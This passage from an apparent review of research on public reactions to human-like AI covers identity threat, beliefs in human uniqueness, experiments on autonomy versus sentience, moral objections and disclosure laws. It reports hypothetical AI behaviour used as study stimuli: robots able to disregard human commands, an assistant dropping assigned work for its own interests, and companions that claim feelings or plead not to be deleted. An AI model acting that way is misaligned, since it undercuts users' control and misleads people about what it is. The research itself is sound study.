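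The damage score mixes symbolic and realistic threats. Lessening the value of human existence is a symbolic threat, and controlling humans is a clearly realistic one. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the pattern was similar for each statement. If so, a human face made people somewhat more afraid that a robot would take control, which the argument about group boundaries doesn't predict. Perhaps people who dislike a robot's appearance rate it badly on everything, or perhaps they assume that a machine with a human body has human ambitions.

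According to Giger and colleagues, Müller and others also found that more human-looking robots made a worse impression because they reduced the distinction between humans and machines. Ferrari and colleagues note that Japanese participants also saw androids as a greater threat to human identity than humanoid robots, although some researchers had expected these participants to be more relaxed about androids.

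A lifelike robot may not seem like a rival, though, unless people also believe it can do things better than they can. In an experiment by Yogeeswaran and others, summarised by Giger and colleagues, people felt more identity threat after a film of a lifelike android than after one of the small plastic robot NAO, but only if the researchers had told them that robots could outperform humans at various physical and mental tasks.

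Photographs also leave out whatever people learn by meeting a robot. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which 24 people interacted with the android Geminoid HI-1, and 45 of their 70 comments included some positive feeling.

The impostor argument should apply to writing as well as to faces, because a chatbot can pass for a person in text more easily than an android can face to face. Ferrari and colleagues suggest that a visible mark on androids, such as a tattoo or special clothing, might help preserve the distinction between androids and people. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a label identifying it as AI. They doubt that a mark would be enough for androids, since the mixture of human and mechanical would remain. A labelled chatbot would likewise still sound like a person.

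### How firmly people believe that humans are unique

If human-like machines threaten people's sense of being special, their reactions to these machines should depend on what they believe is special about humans. Giger and colleagues developed the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale to measure these beliefs and tested it in seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants. Respondents rate statements about what a robot could never be, "even if ultrasophisticated", from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). The table gives average agreement in the two largest samples.

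| What the statement claims about robots | 204 people | 330 people |
|---|---|---|
| Will never count as human beings | 6.58 | 5.80 |
| Will never feel the same emotions as humans | 5.88 | 5.33 |
| Will always be mechanical imitations of humans | 5.78 | 5.44 |
| Will never have consciousness | 5.25 | 4.99 |
| Will never have morality | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Will never use language as humans do | 4.48 | 4.26 |

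The final scale has five statements because it fitted the data better without the one about counting as a human being. Giger and colleagues chose topics that philosophers and psychologists regard as central to being human and that the media had already discussed in connection with robots.

People were least sure about the statement on language, and their answers to it varied the most. The journal received the paper in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, so most respondents probably hadn't talked to a fluent chatbot when they answered. People today might be even less sure.

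The statements are predictions about what is possible. None of them expresses fear or a judgment that it would be bad if a robot became conscious. Someone who is certain that no machine can ever feel might therefore be quite relaxed about robots, while someone who thinks a machine could feel as soon as next year has more reason to feel threatened.

Among 187 people, those who believed more strongly in human uniqueness tended to have more negative attitudes to robots with human traits (a correlation of 0.50 in size) and, less strongly, to interacting with robots (0.34). The correlations appear as negative because Giger's team reversed the scoring of the attitude scale so that high scores meant favourable views. The same reversal probably explains the puzzling negative correlations in the 2015 Polish paper, since Giger and Pochwatko worked on both papers.

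Religious people agreed with the statements slightly more than others (0.18), and people who liked science fiction agreed less (−0.26). Many participants were students or young adults who had received the questionnaire from acquaintances. All the statements are worded in the same direction, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will appear to believe firmly in human uniqueness.

In two smaller studies, participants stated their beliefs about human uniqueness and then watched a film of either Snackbot, a wheeled robot that carries a tray, or Actroid, the lifelike android from the Polish study of attitudes. Among 100 people, those who believed more strongly in human uniqueness saw less warmth in the robot (−0.34) but not reliably less competence (−0.19). This fits the usual pattern, in which people readily attribute ability to machines but not feeling.

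The other study asked 60 people about emotions such as fear, disgust and threat. Stronger believers reported more of these emotions for Actroid (a correlation of 0.49), but the relationship was weak for Snackbot (0.15). Only 30 people watched each film, so the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance, though it makes sense that such beliefs would matter more for a more humanlike robot.

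Dawid Ratajczyk found a similar pattern with virtual characters in a study included in *Perceiving Artificial Agents*. In the study, 94 people met four characters in a simulated café, either in virtual reality or on an ordinary screen. The characters ranged from clearly robotic to clearly human-like, and participants found the moderately human-like one the eeriest. People who believed more strongly in human uniqueness found that character, but not the other three, eerier than other people did. Ratajczyk concludes that such beliefs can deepen the uncanny valley.

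An American study by MacDorman and Entezari, which Ferrari and colleagues cite, adds some support. People who regarded robots and humans as mutually exclusive categories found androids eerier and felt less warmth towards them.

In all three results, these beliefs matter most for machines that seem almost human. The results are still correlations, and Ratajczyk's appeared for only one of four characters. Giger's participants reported their beliefs before they saw a robot, so the film can't have produced those beliefs. But a general dislike of robots could make someone both deny that robots will ever be conscious and feel uneasy about Actroid.

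### Redrawing the line

People who feel that a machine has come too close to being human can change their idea of what makes humans special instead of rejecting the machine. Kaplan, cited by Ferrari and colleagues, observed that people stopped thinking of chess as a typically human skill once machines could play it.

In *The AI Effect* (2023), Santoro and Monin tested whether news about AI has this result. They first sorted human attributes into those that people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those that people see as distinctively human, such as humour, personality and holding beliefs.

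In the main experiment, according to Stanford University's business school, half of about 800 participants read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. They all then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes, including personality, morality and relationships, as more essential than the other group did.

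Readers gave more weight to what AI seemed unable to do, but no less weight to logic, memory or language. The chess example therefore describes a larger change than the experiments found. In another experiment, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

Something similar may happen when people judge art. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that after the release of ChatGPT, contributors to Reddit art forums and Artnet critics gave more importance to criteria that can't apply to AI. In an experiment, people gave these criteria more weight when rating a human-made sculpture if they had first evaluated one made by AI.

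These findings fit the idea of a symbolic threat, because people who feel their group has become less distinctive often respond by stressing the differences that remain. But rating morality as essential to being human isn't a sign of fear. Someone could read about AI, conclude that relationships matter more than logic, and feel calm. A change in what people value also doesn't show whether they will avoid the machine that prompted it.

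The experiments took place in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such models routinely still feel threatened. Their list of distinctively human attributes may also be out of date, since it includes humour and personality, which many users now perceive in chatbots.

*Large language models have divergent effects on self perceptions* compared people's answers before and after they read responses from language models. Afterwards, people rated their own capacities for agency and experience more highly but saw both as less uniquely human.

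The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a trait can be essential to being human without being unique to humans, as breathing is. Still, belief in human uniqueness may weaken as people read more of what chatbots write, which matters if that belief drives some of the unease about AI. Reading an article about AI may prompt people to defend the boundary between humans and machines, while talking with an AI may make that boundary seem less important. No experiment has yet compared the two directly.

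### Robots that can disregard commands

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) ran an early test of how people respond to robots that act independently. They showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks, telling some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands.

People who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain these attitudes, but the threat to jobs, resources and safety was often the stronger factor.

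This supports the expectation that independent action is mainly a realistic threat, but shows that it isn't purely one. Viewers who believed a robot could refuse an order felt that it encroached on something human, even though its appearance hadn't changed.

Złotowski and colleagues described robots that could both act alone and ignore people. These qualities needn't go together, since a robot can work without supervision and still stop when someone tells it to. The second quality is presumably the more frightening, so the result may not fully apply to AI agents, which developers intend to work alone but not to disobey.

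### Corion, an assistant that acts alone or has feelings

Stories about AI usually present independence and feelings together. Pauketat and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 American adults to separate the two. They define autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel, which correspond roughly to agency and experience.

Three pilot studies, involving 374 people, examined what the public understands by "autonomy" and "sentience". People associated autonomy with independence, freedom, making decisions and control. They associated sentience with feeling, but also with thinking, self-awareness and even free will. The public idea of a sentient machine therefore already includes some independence.

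In the main experiments, participants read about Corion, a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Its description varied:

- The autonomous Corion could switch itself on at any time. When a breeze cooled the room, it dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead.
- The non-autonomous Corion couldn't ever switch itself on, and stayed off until someone needed a calculation.
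- The sentient Corion had moods and emotions, and felt intense pleasure at the breeze.
- The non-sentient Corion had no senses or moods and felt nothing.

All participants also read about a day when Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues finished for the day. They then rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general. Three of the questions measured perceived harm, for example whether AI may harm future generations. Three measured support for bans on advanced AI, and others covered moral consideration, such as whether AI deserves respect.

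The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth also left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case the labels had influenced people.

The table shows the effect of each quality on three of the outcomes. The numbers for the first two experiments are differences measured in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Those for the other two are partial eta squared (ηp²), the share of the variation in answers that a quality accounts for after excluding variation explained by the other quality.

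| Experiment | Quality | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans | Belief that AI deserves good treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | Autonomy | Higher (*d* = 0.28) | No reliable change | Higher (*d* = 0.44) |
| 2 (256 people) | Sentience | Higher (*d* = 0.32) | Higher (*d* = 0.30) | Higher, but not quite significant (*d* = 0.24) |
| 3 (741 people) | Autonomy | Higher (ηp² = .01) | No reliable change | Higher (ηp² = .01) |
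| 3 (741 people) | Sentience | No reliable change | Lower (ηp² = .01) | Higher (ηp² = .04) |
| 4 (1,451 people) | Autonomy | Higher (ηp² = .003) | No reliable change | Higher (ηp² = .02) |
| 4 (1,451 people) | Sentience | No reliable change | No reliable change | Higher (ηp² = .02) |

#### Harm

Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that tested it, but only slightly. The difference was about half a point on a 7-point scale in the first experiment, and roughly 0.24 and 0.11 standard deviations in the third and fourth. The fourth experiment had the largest sample, and its effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). In that experiment, whether Corion was autonomous explained about 0.3% of the variation in how harmful people thought AI was.

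In the first experiment, the autonomous description raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100. People believed what they read about Corion, but it hardly changed their view of AI as a whole.

Sentience raised perceived harm only in the second experiment, where the description didn't mention autonomy. Readers appear to have inferred autonomy from sentience, since they rated the sentient Corion as much more autonomous than the non-sentient one (*d* = 1.64). Once the later experiments specified both qualities, the effect of sentience on harm disappeared. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that a feeling machine may alarm people because they assume it also has a will of its own, and an exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment supports this. A simpler possible explanation they mention is that public discussion of AI had changed by the third experiment, which took place after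 ChatGPT's release.

A machine that was both autonomous and sentient was not consistently the most alarming. In the third experiment, people who read about an autonomous and sentient Corion saw more harm in AI than those who read about one that was only sentient or neither (both p = 0.049). In the larger fourth experiment, no two versions differed reliably.

The paper reports that 114 people failed the attention check in one group of the fourth experiment, compared with 9 to 22 in the other groups. The 114 is almost certainly a misprint for 14, because the reported total of 1,451 participants adds up only with that number. If 114 people had failed, the groups would have been hard to compare.

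#### Bans and moral consideration

Autonomy never increased support for bans, although people who saw more harm in AI were more in favour of banning it (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). Sentience increased support in one experiment, reduced it in the next and had no effect in the last.

The choice of questions may partly explain this. One is about a global ban on "AI-enhanced humans", and a story about an assistant that reads about the weather gives people little reason to change their minds about such a ban. Support for a rule requiring agents to get permission before acting might have risen more.

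People who read about a sentient Corion gave AI more moral consideration, agreeing more that it deserves good treatment and fairness, though one result in the second experiment was borderline. Autonomy usually raised moral consideration too, but in the two combined experiments its effects were mostly smaller than those of sentience and never larger.

These results are partly at odds with the idea that machines with feelings threaten people. Participants who learned that Corion enjoyed a breeze mostly became somewhat more considerate towards AI and no more afraid of it. The story of the unfair boss may have encouraged sympathy, although every version included it.

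When Pauketat and colleagues pooled the four experiments, sentience had larger effects than autonomy, averaged across all outcomes (0.90 versus 0.70 standard deviations). The largest effects were on how much mind people saw in Corion. But autonomy affected perceived harm more reliably than sentience did.

#### Harm and eeriness

Pauketat and colleagues found that sentience didn't reliably raise perceived harm, while Gray and Wegner's participants were much more uneasy about a computer that could feel than about one that could plan. Both results can hold, because a person can find a machine creepy without thinking it will hurt anyone. Gray and Wegner asked people how unnerved they felt by a particular computer, whereas Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI is dangerous.

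The questions about harm are also a poor test of symbolic threat. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't distinguish it from realistic threat, and the example about future generations sounds more like the latter. If the sentient Corion made people feel less special, their answers to these questions might not have shown it.

Together, the experiments suggest that apparent feelings tend to make a machine seem eerie, while independence tends to make it seem dangerous. No single study has measured both reactions to both qualities in enough detail to confirm this. The difference is probably one of degree, since Appel and colleagues found that a robot that plans also seemed somewhat eerie.

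### What this means for AI agents

The Corion experiments suggest that independent action, the main human-like quality of most AI agents, is enough to cause some alarm, whether or not the agent seems human.

The evidence for the second point is indirect. In the third experiment, sentience accounted for 61% of the variation in how much mind people saw in Corion, and autonomy for 14%. In the fourth, the figures were 49% and 11%. If people feared AI because it seemed to have a human-like mind, sentience should have frightened them more than autonomy did. But it was autonomy that raised perceived harm.

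Much of the fear of AI agents may therefore be concern about AI in general rather than fear of human-like AI. Some of the reaction may still come from a perceived threat to human identity, as Złotowski and colleagues found with robots that could refuse orders.

It is harder to estimate how strongly people react to the agents they can use now. Corion's descriptions were extremes, since one version couldn't switch itself on and the other abandoned its assigned work to follow its own interests. Current agents are meant to fall in between, choosing the steps toward a goal the user has set. People might be comfortable with a machine that chooses its own steps but afraid of one that chooses its own goals, and the experiments can't show at what point they become uncomfortable.

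The autonomous Corion, which read about wind, was also harmless. The robots in Złotowski and colleagues' video could disregard people, which may be why its viewers turned against robotics research, whereas people who read about Corion were no more supportive of bans. An agent that had once ignored an instruction might cause far more alarm than Corion did, particularly among people who had lost work because of it.

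If loss of control is the main worry, giving people more control should help. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that organisations let employees adjust how much autonomy an AI teammate has. For instance, an employee could require an agent to ask before it spends money, and relax the rule later. This would do little for people who object that machines are taking over abilities that ought to be human.

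All of these studies used descriptions, photographs or videos of machines, and none had people give a task to a working agent and watch what it did. Pauketat and colleagues also measured how threatening people found AI in general, but not how threatening they found Corion or whether they were willing to use it. One story about a fictional assistant may be too little to shift opinions about AI as a whole, especially when 48% of American adults agreed in a 2023 survey that AI is likely to cause human extinction. People might have reacted more strongly to Corion itself.

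They might also have wanted to use it. A person could finish reading about Corion slightly more worried about AI's effect on future generations and still let an agent file their expenses.

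## Moral objections to human-like AI

Someone may refuse to let an agent do human work because she thinks it wrong, even if she expects no harm from it and feels no unease. For example, a retired nurse might think it wrong to sell lonely people a companion that claims to love them, and want the company to stop, even if she found the companion charming when she tried it. People can also feel uneasy without objecting morally, as when someone shudders at an android's face but does not think its makers did anything wrong.

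### Telling "wrong" from "unpleasant"

Researchers mostly distinguish moral objections from other reluctance to use AI by asking whether the objection would survive proof that the system works well, and whether the person thinks it applies to everyone. Someone who avoids a medical chatbot because it makes mistakes should relent when the mistakes stop, but someone who thinks no machine should tell a patient she is dying has no reason to. People who merely dislike talking to chatbots don't usually want to stop others from doing it.

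In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans about different uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents said that they would keep their view whatever the consequences, that the scale of the use made no difference, and that their judgement applied universally. Psychologists treat such answers as signs of moral conviction.

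"Most opponents" is easy to misread as "most people". When 44% of the sample are opponents, most opponents could be as few as 23% of the sample, and for the least contested use they could be under 4%.

One general attitude toward AI explained people's answers about its different uses better than a separate attitude to each use did. This makes it harder to claim that people object to human-likeness. The uses included art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). A romantic companion resembles a person far more than a legal tool does, so someone who condemns both may be objecting to AI as such. The nurse, who would drop her objection if the companion stopped claiming to love people, may be less typical.

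These convictions seem to affect behaviour. The researchers invited participants back 75 or 573 days after the survey and gave them a task that AI could help with. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. After such a long gap, few can have been trying to match answers they remembered. But the result is a correlation, and people who moralise AI may also have less practice with it.

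Opponents typically defended their position on practical grounds, even though practical evidence would not have changed it. People may offer practical reasons because they expect a stranger to find them persuasive, and a conviction that ignores consequences isn't necessarily thoughtless, since many people would oppose torture even if it worked. It is therefore too hasty to conclude, as the summary on Marginal Revolution does, that anyone who hears one weak reason after another is probably "watching someone feel", not think. In an essay that the psychologist Michael Inzlicht reprinted in August 2026, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that treating AI as wrong in itself could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given the facts about AI and how people come to moralise things.

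Resistance to automating jobs falls when people imagine AI performing better. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults to rate a sample of 940 occupations twice, first with AI as it was in 2025 and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. They still opposed automating a small group, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the AI was.

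These jobs involve care, emotional labour or spiritual leadership, which fits the idea that people object most where a machine would have to act most like a person. But people also had moral reservations about AI fraud examiners, whose job doesn't require much warmth. The test can also count disbelief as moral objection, because a respondent who can't believe that an AI could ever be a better therapist will still refuse one after the researchers tell her to assume it is better.

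Much of the reluctance about AI in social roles is personal rather than moral. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, asked 200 American adults about chatbots and robots that would, for instance, notice when an elderly parent had fallen or a hospital patient was distressed. Participants were told to assume that the system performed at least as well as an average human. In all 12 scenarios, they were more glad that the service existed for others than willing to seek it out themselves, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who thought these systems were wrong would presumably not be glad that others had them. However, some participants may not have needed the service, and none of the scenarios involved a machine that professes love.

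### Three arguments

Three arguments account for most moral objections to human-like AI. What would satisfy an objector likely depends on which argument they make.

#### The missing-mind argument

1. Some tasks, such as sentencing an offender or comforting a widow, call for someone who can feel or who understands right and wrong.
2. Machines can do neither.
3. It is therefore wrong to give such tasks to machines.

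The objection that judging calls for feelings is a moral one only if feelings matter even when the outcome is the same. If they matter only because they lead to better sentences, then a machine that reaches equally good sentences without them is good enough, and the objection is about performance. A defender might say that a convicted person is owed a judge who grasps what ten years in prison is like. A critic can answer that feelings also make judges angry and partial, and that some defendants would prefer a judge without feelings.

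The second premise is a belief about machines, and people can change their minds about it. Someone who became convinced that a system really understood suffering would no longer have this reason for keeping it out of a courtroom.

#### The deception argument

1. A companion that tells its user "I missed you" invites her to believe that it has feelings.
2. It has none.
3. A company that knowingly encourages a false belief in order to profit from it is deceiving its customer, which is wrong.
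4. It is therefore wrong to sell such a companion.

The usual reply to the objection that human-like AI deceives people is that nobody is fooled. If Clark and Fischer are right that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character, the user of an AI companion is no more deceived than a theatre audience. Many people also seem unmoved by machines' claims to feel. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, found that Americans rated deleting an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" at 4.75 on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). People who believed the companion would presumably have found deleting it less acceptable.

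But those respondents were judging a sentence in a questionnaire, which is different from talking to a companion every night for a year. A companion's user also differs from a theater audience, which knows when the play ends. The member of the Reddit forum who wrote that her companion isn't "real" but that she loves him holds no obviously false belief, yet the company still profits from her attachment. If that is wrong, it may be closer to exploitation than to deception.

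#### The trespass argument

1. Some capacities, such as loving someone or making art, belong to human beings and give human life part of its worth.
2. A machine that displays them, even in imitation, cheapens them.
3. It is wrong to cheapen what gives human life its worth.
4. It is therefore wrong to build such a machine.

One moral objection builds on the symbolic threat to human identity. It holds that certain capacities make humans special and that copying them in machines devalues them. The first premise is hard to pin down because people revise the list of special capacities when machines acquire them, as they did with chess. The second is disputable because copies often leave the value of the original intact. Recorded music, for example, didn't make singing at a funeral worthless. A defender could reply that an AI companion competes with human love in a way that a recording doesn't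 compete with a mourner's singing, because people can settle for the companion and stop looking for anyone else. That worry is plausible, but it concerns effects on human relationships, so it depends on evidence about those effects.

#### What each argument predicts

None of these arguments gives people much reason to drop their objections when a machine merely performs better, which is one of the changes the researchers tested. The arguments have different implications for other changes.

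| Change | Missing mind | Deception | Trespass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine seems more human | Less resistance | More resistance | More resistance |
| A clear label identifies it as AI | No less resistance | Less resistance | Little change |
| People become convinced that it really feels | Less resistance | Less resistance | More resistance |

Under the missing-mind argument, human-likeness reduces objections to a machine only if people take it as a sign of a real mind. Realistic skin alone, for example, shouldn't make people more willing to be sentenced by an android.

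The difference between deception and trespass is clearest in the last row. If a machine's feelings are real, nobody is lying about them, but the machine has then taken over a human capacity completely. The Corion experiments come closest to testing this, because the researchers told some participants that the assistant had emotions. This made people more considerate towards AI but not consistently more in favour of bans. Under the trespass argument, one would expect more support for bans, although an assistant that enjoys a breeze is a milder case of trespass than one that falls in love.

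### Machines that make moral decisions

The best-known evidence for the missing-mind argument comes from Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. They start from Kant's view that moral decisions require reason and Hume's view that they also require sentiment. Researchers who study mind perception call these capacities agency and experience. If ordinary people think that moral decisions need both, they should see machines as unqualified on both counts.

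Participants read about a decision that affected human lives, made by either a person or a machine. They then rated three statements from 1 to 5: that it was appropriate for this decision-maker to decide, that the decision-maker should be the one to decide, and that the decision-maker should be forbidden from deciding. The researchers combined the ratings into a permissibility score. The third statement makes this a measure of moral objection, because agreeing with it means supporting a rule rather than expressing a preference.

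| Decision | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| Risky surgery that saves a child from paralysis | 2.71 | 3.43 |

The machine scored lower than a human even when the surgery succeeded, so people weren't just assuming that it would decide badly. But the gap was only about half as large as for driving. On average, people thought a human driver much more acceptable than a self-driving car, but the car scored just below the neutral point of 3, so they didn't clearly want to forbid it.

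Participants saw less agency and much less experience in the machines, and these perceptions statistically explained much of the gap. Both mattered for the missile strike, but only the machine's apparent lack of agency mattered for the successful surgery. People may therefore sometimes object because machines seem unable to think, rather than unable to feel.

A further study gives the argument better support because it involved no machine, so the trespass argument can't explain its results. Bigman and Gray described a human officer, Colonel Jones, to 485 people, varying how well he could think (his agency) and how much he could feel. Participants found it less permissible for him to order a risky missile strike if he lacked feeling (2.76 against 3.24) or agency (2.71 against 3.27).

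The studies also include a direct test of whether human-likeness lowers resistance. Some participants heard a medical computer called HealthComp speak in an expressive voice and claim to have emotions, while others heard it speak in a flat voice and deny having any. Participants rated the emotional version only slightly more capable of feeling (1.95 out of 5, compared with 1.14) and no more acceptable as a decision-maker (2.43 compared with 2.29, a difference well within chance).

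A statistical breakdown suggested that two effects had cancelled out. The more mind people saw in HealthComp, the more permissible they found its decision, but something else about the emotional version made the decision seem less permissible by about the same amount. Bigman and Gray suspect the uncanny valley, though they call this study relatively inconclusive and advise caution. Another possible explanation, in line with the deception argument, is that a hospital computer claiming to feel emotion in a warm voice sounds false.

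Many people did choose the machine when they could see that it performed better. When a doctor and HealthComp both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose HealthComp to make the decision. When HealthComp's success rate rose to 95%, 72% chose it. The remaining 28% preferred the doctor, who still failed 25% of the time, compared with 5% for HealthComp. Unless they disbelieved these figures, those participants come closest to having a strictly moral objection.

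The persuasion proved fragile in a separate group, where each person rated only one decision-maker. An expert HealthComp scored slightly below an average doctor (2.63 against 2.94), although the difference wasn't quite significant. Limiting the machine to an advisory role worked better. Of 100 people given the choice, 64 chose a doctor advised by HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose HealthComp alone.

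*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) gives other reasons for this reluctance that have nothing to do with minds: moral decisions can have grave consequences, dilemmas tend to be new and rare, and an AI's decisions are hard to explain. Feeling also may not be the quality people most want. Pauketat and colleagues cite an experiment with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other. People trusted robots that expressed moral values more than robots that expressed emotions.

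These studies also probably aren't about human-like AI. Participants read about "an autonomous statistics-based computer system", whose only human-like feature is that it makes decisions on its own. If they objected because it lacked a mind, they thought it wasn't human enough for a human role.

### Fear of AI in six occupations

In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues turned a similar idea into a general model. They propose that people compare the traits a job requires with the traits AI could have, and fear AI in that job to the extent that it falls short.

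Researchers surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good member of each occupation should be. After watching a one-minute video about AI, they rated how far AI "at its full potential" could have these traits, and then how afraid they were of AI in each job.

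The researchers counted how many of a job's requirements each person thought AI could meet. Suppose someone thinks a judge's fairness should be 90 and AI's could reach 70, while a judge's intelligence should be 85 and AI's could reach 95. AI then meets the requirement for intelligence but not the one for fairness. The count runs from 0 to 8.

The model predicted individuals' fear of AI poorly. Each additional requirement that AI met was associated with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale, and the number of requirements met explained 0.4% of the variation in people's answers. It explained 40% of the variation in the average fear of AI for each job in each country. Averaging removes individual differences, so the model is better at predicting where people would fear an AI care worker than which people would.

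Part of the 40% reflects differences between jobs, since some are more demanding and more feared almost everywhere. The figure fell to 15% once the analysis accounted for this. China, Japan and Turkey, where fear was lowest, didn't follow the pattern at all, but Dong and colleagues draw no strong conclusions from three exceptions among 20 countries.

People's ratings of AI's potential did not by themselves predict fear, either for individuals or across countries. For the missing-mind argument, this suggests that making AI seem warmer or more sincere won't calm people unless the AI meets their demands for the particular job. The evidence here supports a more limited claim than "more human-likeness, less resistance".

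AI judges were the first or second most feared in all 20 countries, and more feared than the model predicted. Some of that extra fear may be moral, because people may believe nobody should lose their liberty to a machine, however fair it is. The survey can't confirm this, since participants were asked how afraid they were, not whether using AI judges would be morally wrong. Four of the eight traits, including competence and determination, also have little to do with feeling.

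### Sympathy with a label on it

Sympathy is a hard case for the missing-mind argument because a chatbot's words can be as kind as a friend's. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) tested whether people value the words or the feeling behind them. In the study, 500 participants rated advice written by either a person or a language model. The researchers told 245 of them that a human had written it and 255 that an AI had, regardless of the real author.

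People thought the model's advice showed a better understanding of the other person's feelings than human advice (4.17 against 3.50) and more concern to help (4.28 against 3.93). But they rated advice lower when it had an AI label, both for emotional empathy, or sharing another person's feelings (3.08 against 3.41), and for overall quality (3.60 against 3.91).

This is consistent with the missing-mind argument. People credit a machine with understanding and helpfulness, but value its sympathy less once they know it came from a machine. It is also consistent with the deception argument. If some of the comfort depends on believing that a person wrote the words, an unlabelled chatbot can provide that extra comfort only by misleading people.

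The effects were small (0.21 and 0.26 standard deviations), so a machine's sympathy keeps most of its value when it is labeled. The ratings also measured how good the advice seemed, not whether people thought it was wrong for a machine to offer it.

### Unnatural uses of AI

Evidence for the trespass argument comes mainly from Eriksson and colleagues' survey of 589 American adults. Each participant read descriptions of 12 things people might do with AI or to it, drawn from a list of 100. For each one, participants marked whether it was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was.

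Of the uses on the list, having a romantic relationship with an AI robot was most often called unnatural, by 97% of those who rated it. Unnaturalness lowered a use's acceptability separately from risk and lack of benefit. With the other qualities held equal, the predicted acceptability of a personal use that everybody found unnatural was 1.59 points lower on the 7-point scale than that of one nobody did. For uses by organisations, the difference was 2.62 points. All five qualities together explained 91% of the differences in acceptability between uses, while risk and benefit alone explained 70%.

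Some of this is probably circular, because a person who dislikes a use may tick every bad quality listed. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the ticks of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it. The five qualities then explained 47%, about half as much as before but still substantial. "Unnatural" may also partly mean "pointless", since the uses people found unnatural tended to be those in which they saw little benefit (a correlation of −0.62).

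Ratings of unnaturalness and dishonesty were almost unrelated (0.10), which suggests that trespass and deception are different complaints. However, the dishonesty ratings are a poor measure of the deception argument, because the use people most often called dishonest was deliberately training an AI on biased data, which involves a person cheating rather than a machine pretending to love someone.

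Treating an AI like a person can seem unnatural without seeming wrong. Sixty-five per cent of raters found it unnatural for a business to require its staff to show AI systems the same courtesy as human colleagues, yet the requirement's average rating, 4.45, was on the acceptable side of neutral. Raters found thanking an AI assistant the most acceptable item on the list (6.01). Many people therefore don't take the trespass argument's step from "this belongs to humans" to "it is wrong".

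Art may be a simpler case than romance, because an honestly labeled picture deceives nobody and making one doesn't require caring for another person. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents of AI-generated art disregarded its possible risks and benefits, as did most opponents of AI companionship and legal AI. But some people who oppose AI art are angry that companies trained it on artists' work without paying them, and they could object to that even if the machine had no human qualities.

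People with more experience of AI found its uses somewhat more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22), and those who had experienced a particular use tended to find it less unnatural. Familiarity may weaken the objection, but it is just as possible that people who object avoid AI and so never gain the experience.

### What the law requires

Disclosure laws respond to part of the deception argument. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly are told, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. Providers are exempt if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, so the duty matters most for the most human-like systems.

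California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person would think a chatbot is human, its operator must give a clear notice that it isn't. For users they know are minors, operators must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

In December 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would require human-like AI services to tell users prominently that they are dealing with AI and to remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use.

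The European and Californian notices cover only what the user is talking to, so a clearly labelled AI companion can still tell its user that it missed her. Full compliance with either law would therefore not answer the nurse's objection, since the lonely people she worries about already know that they have bought a program.

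## Does the fear predict willingness to work with AI?

Americans who moralised AI more strongly used it less when researchers later gave them a task it could help with. Unease about human-like AI might also reduce use, even without moral conviction. The most direct evidence is a survey of Polish students in which Sikorski and colleagues measured both fear of AI with human traits and attitudes to using AI at work.

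### Technology-acceptance models

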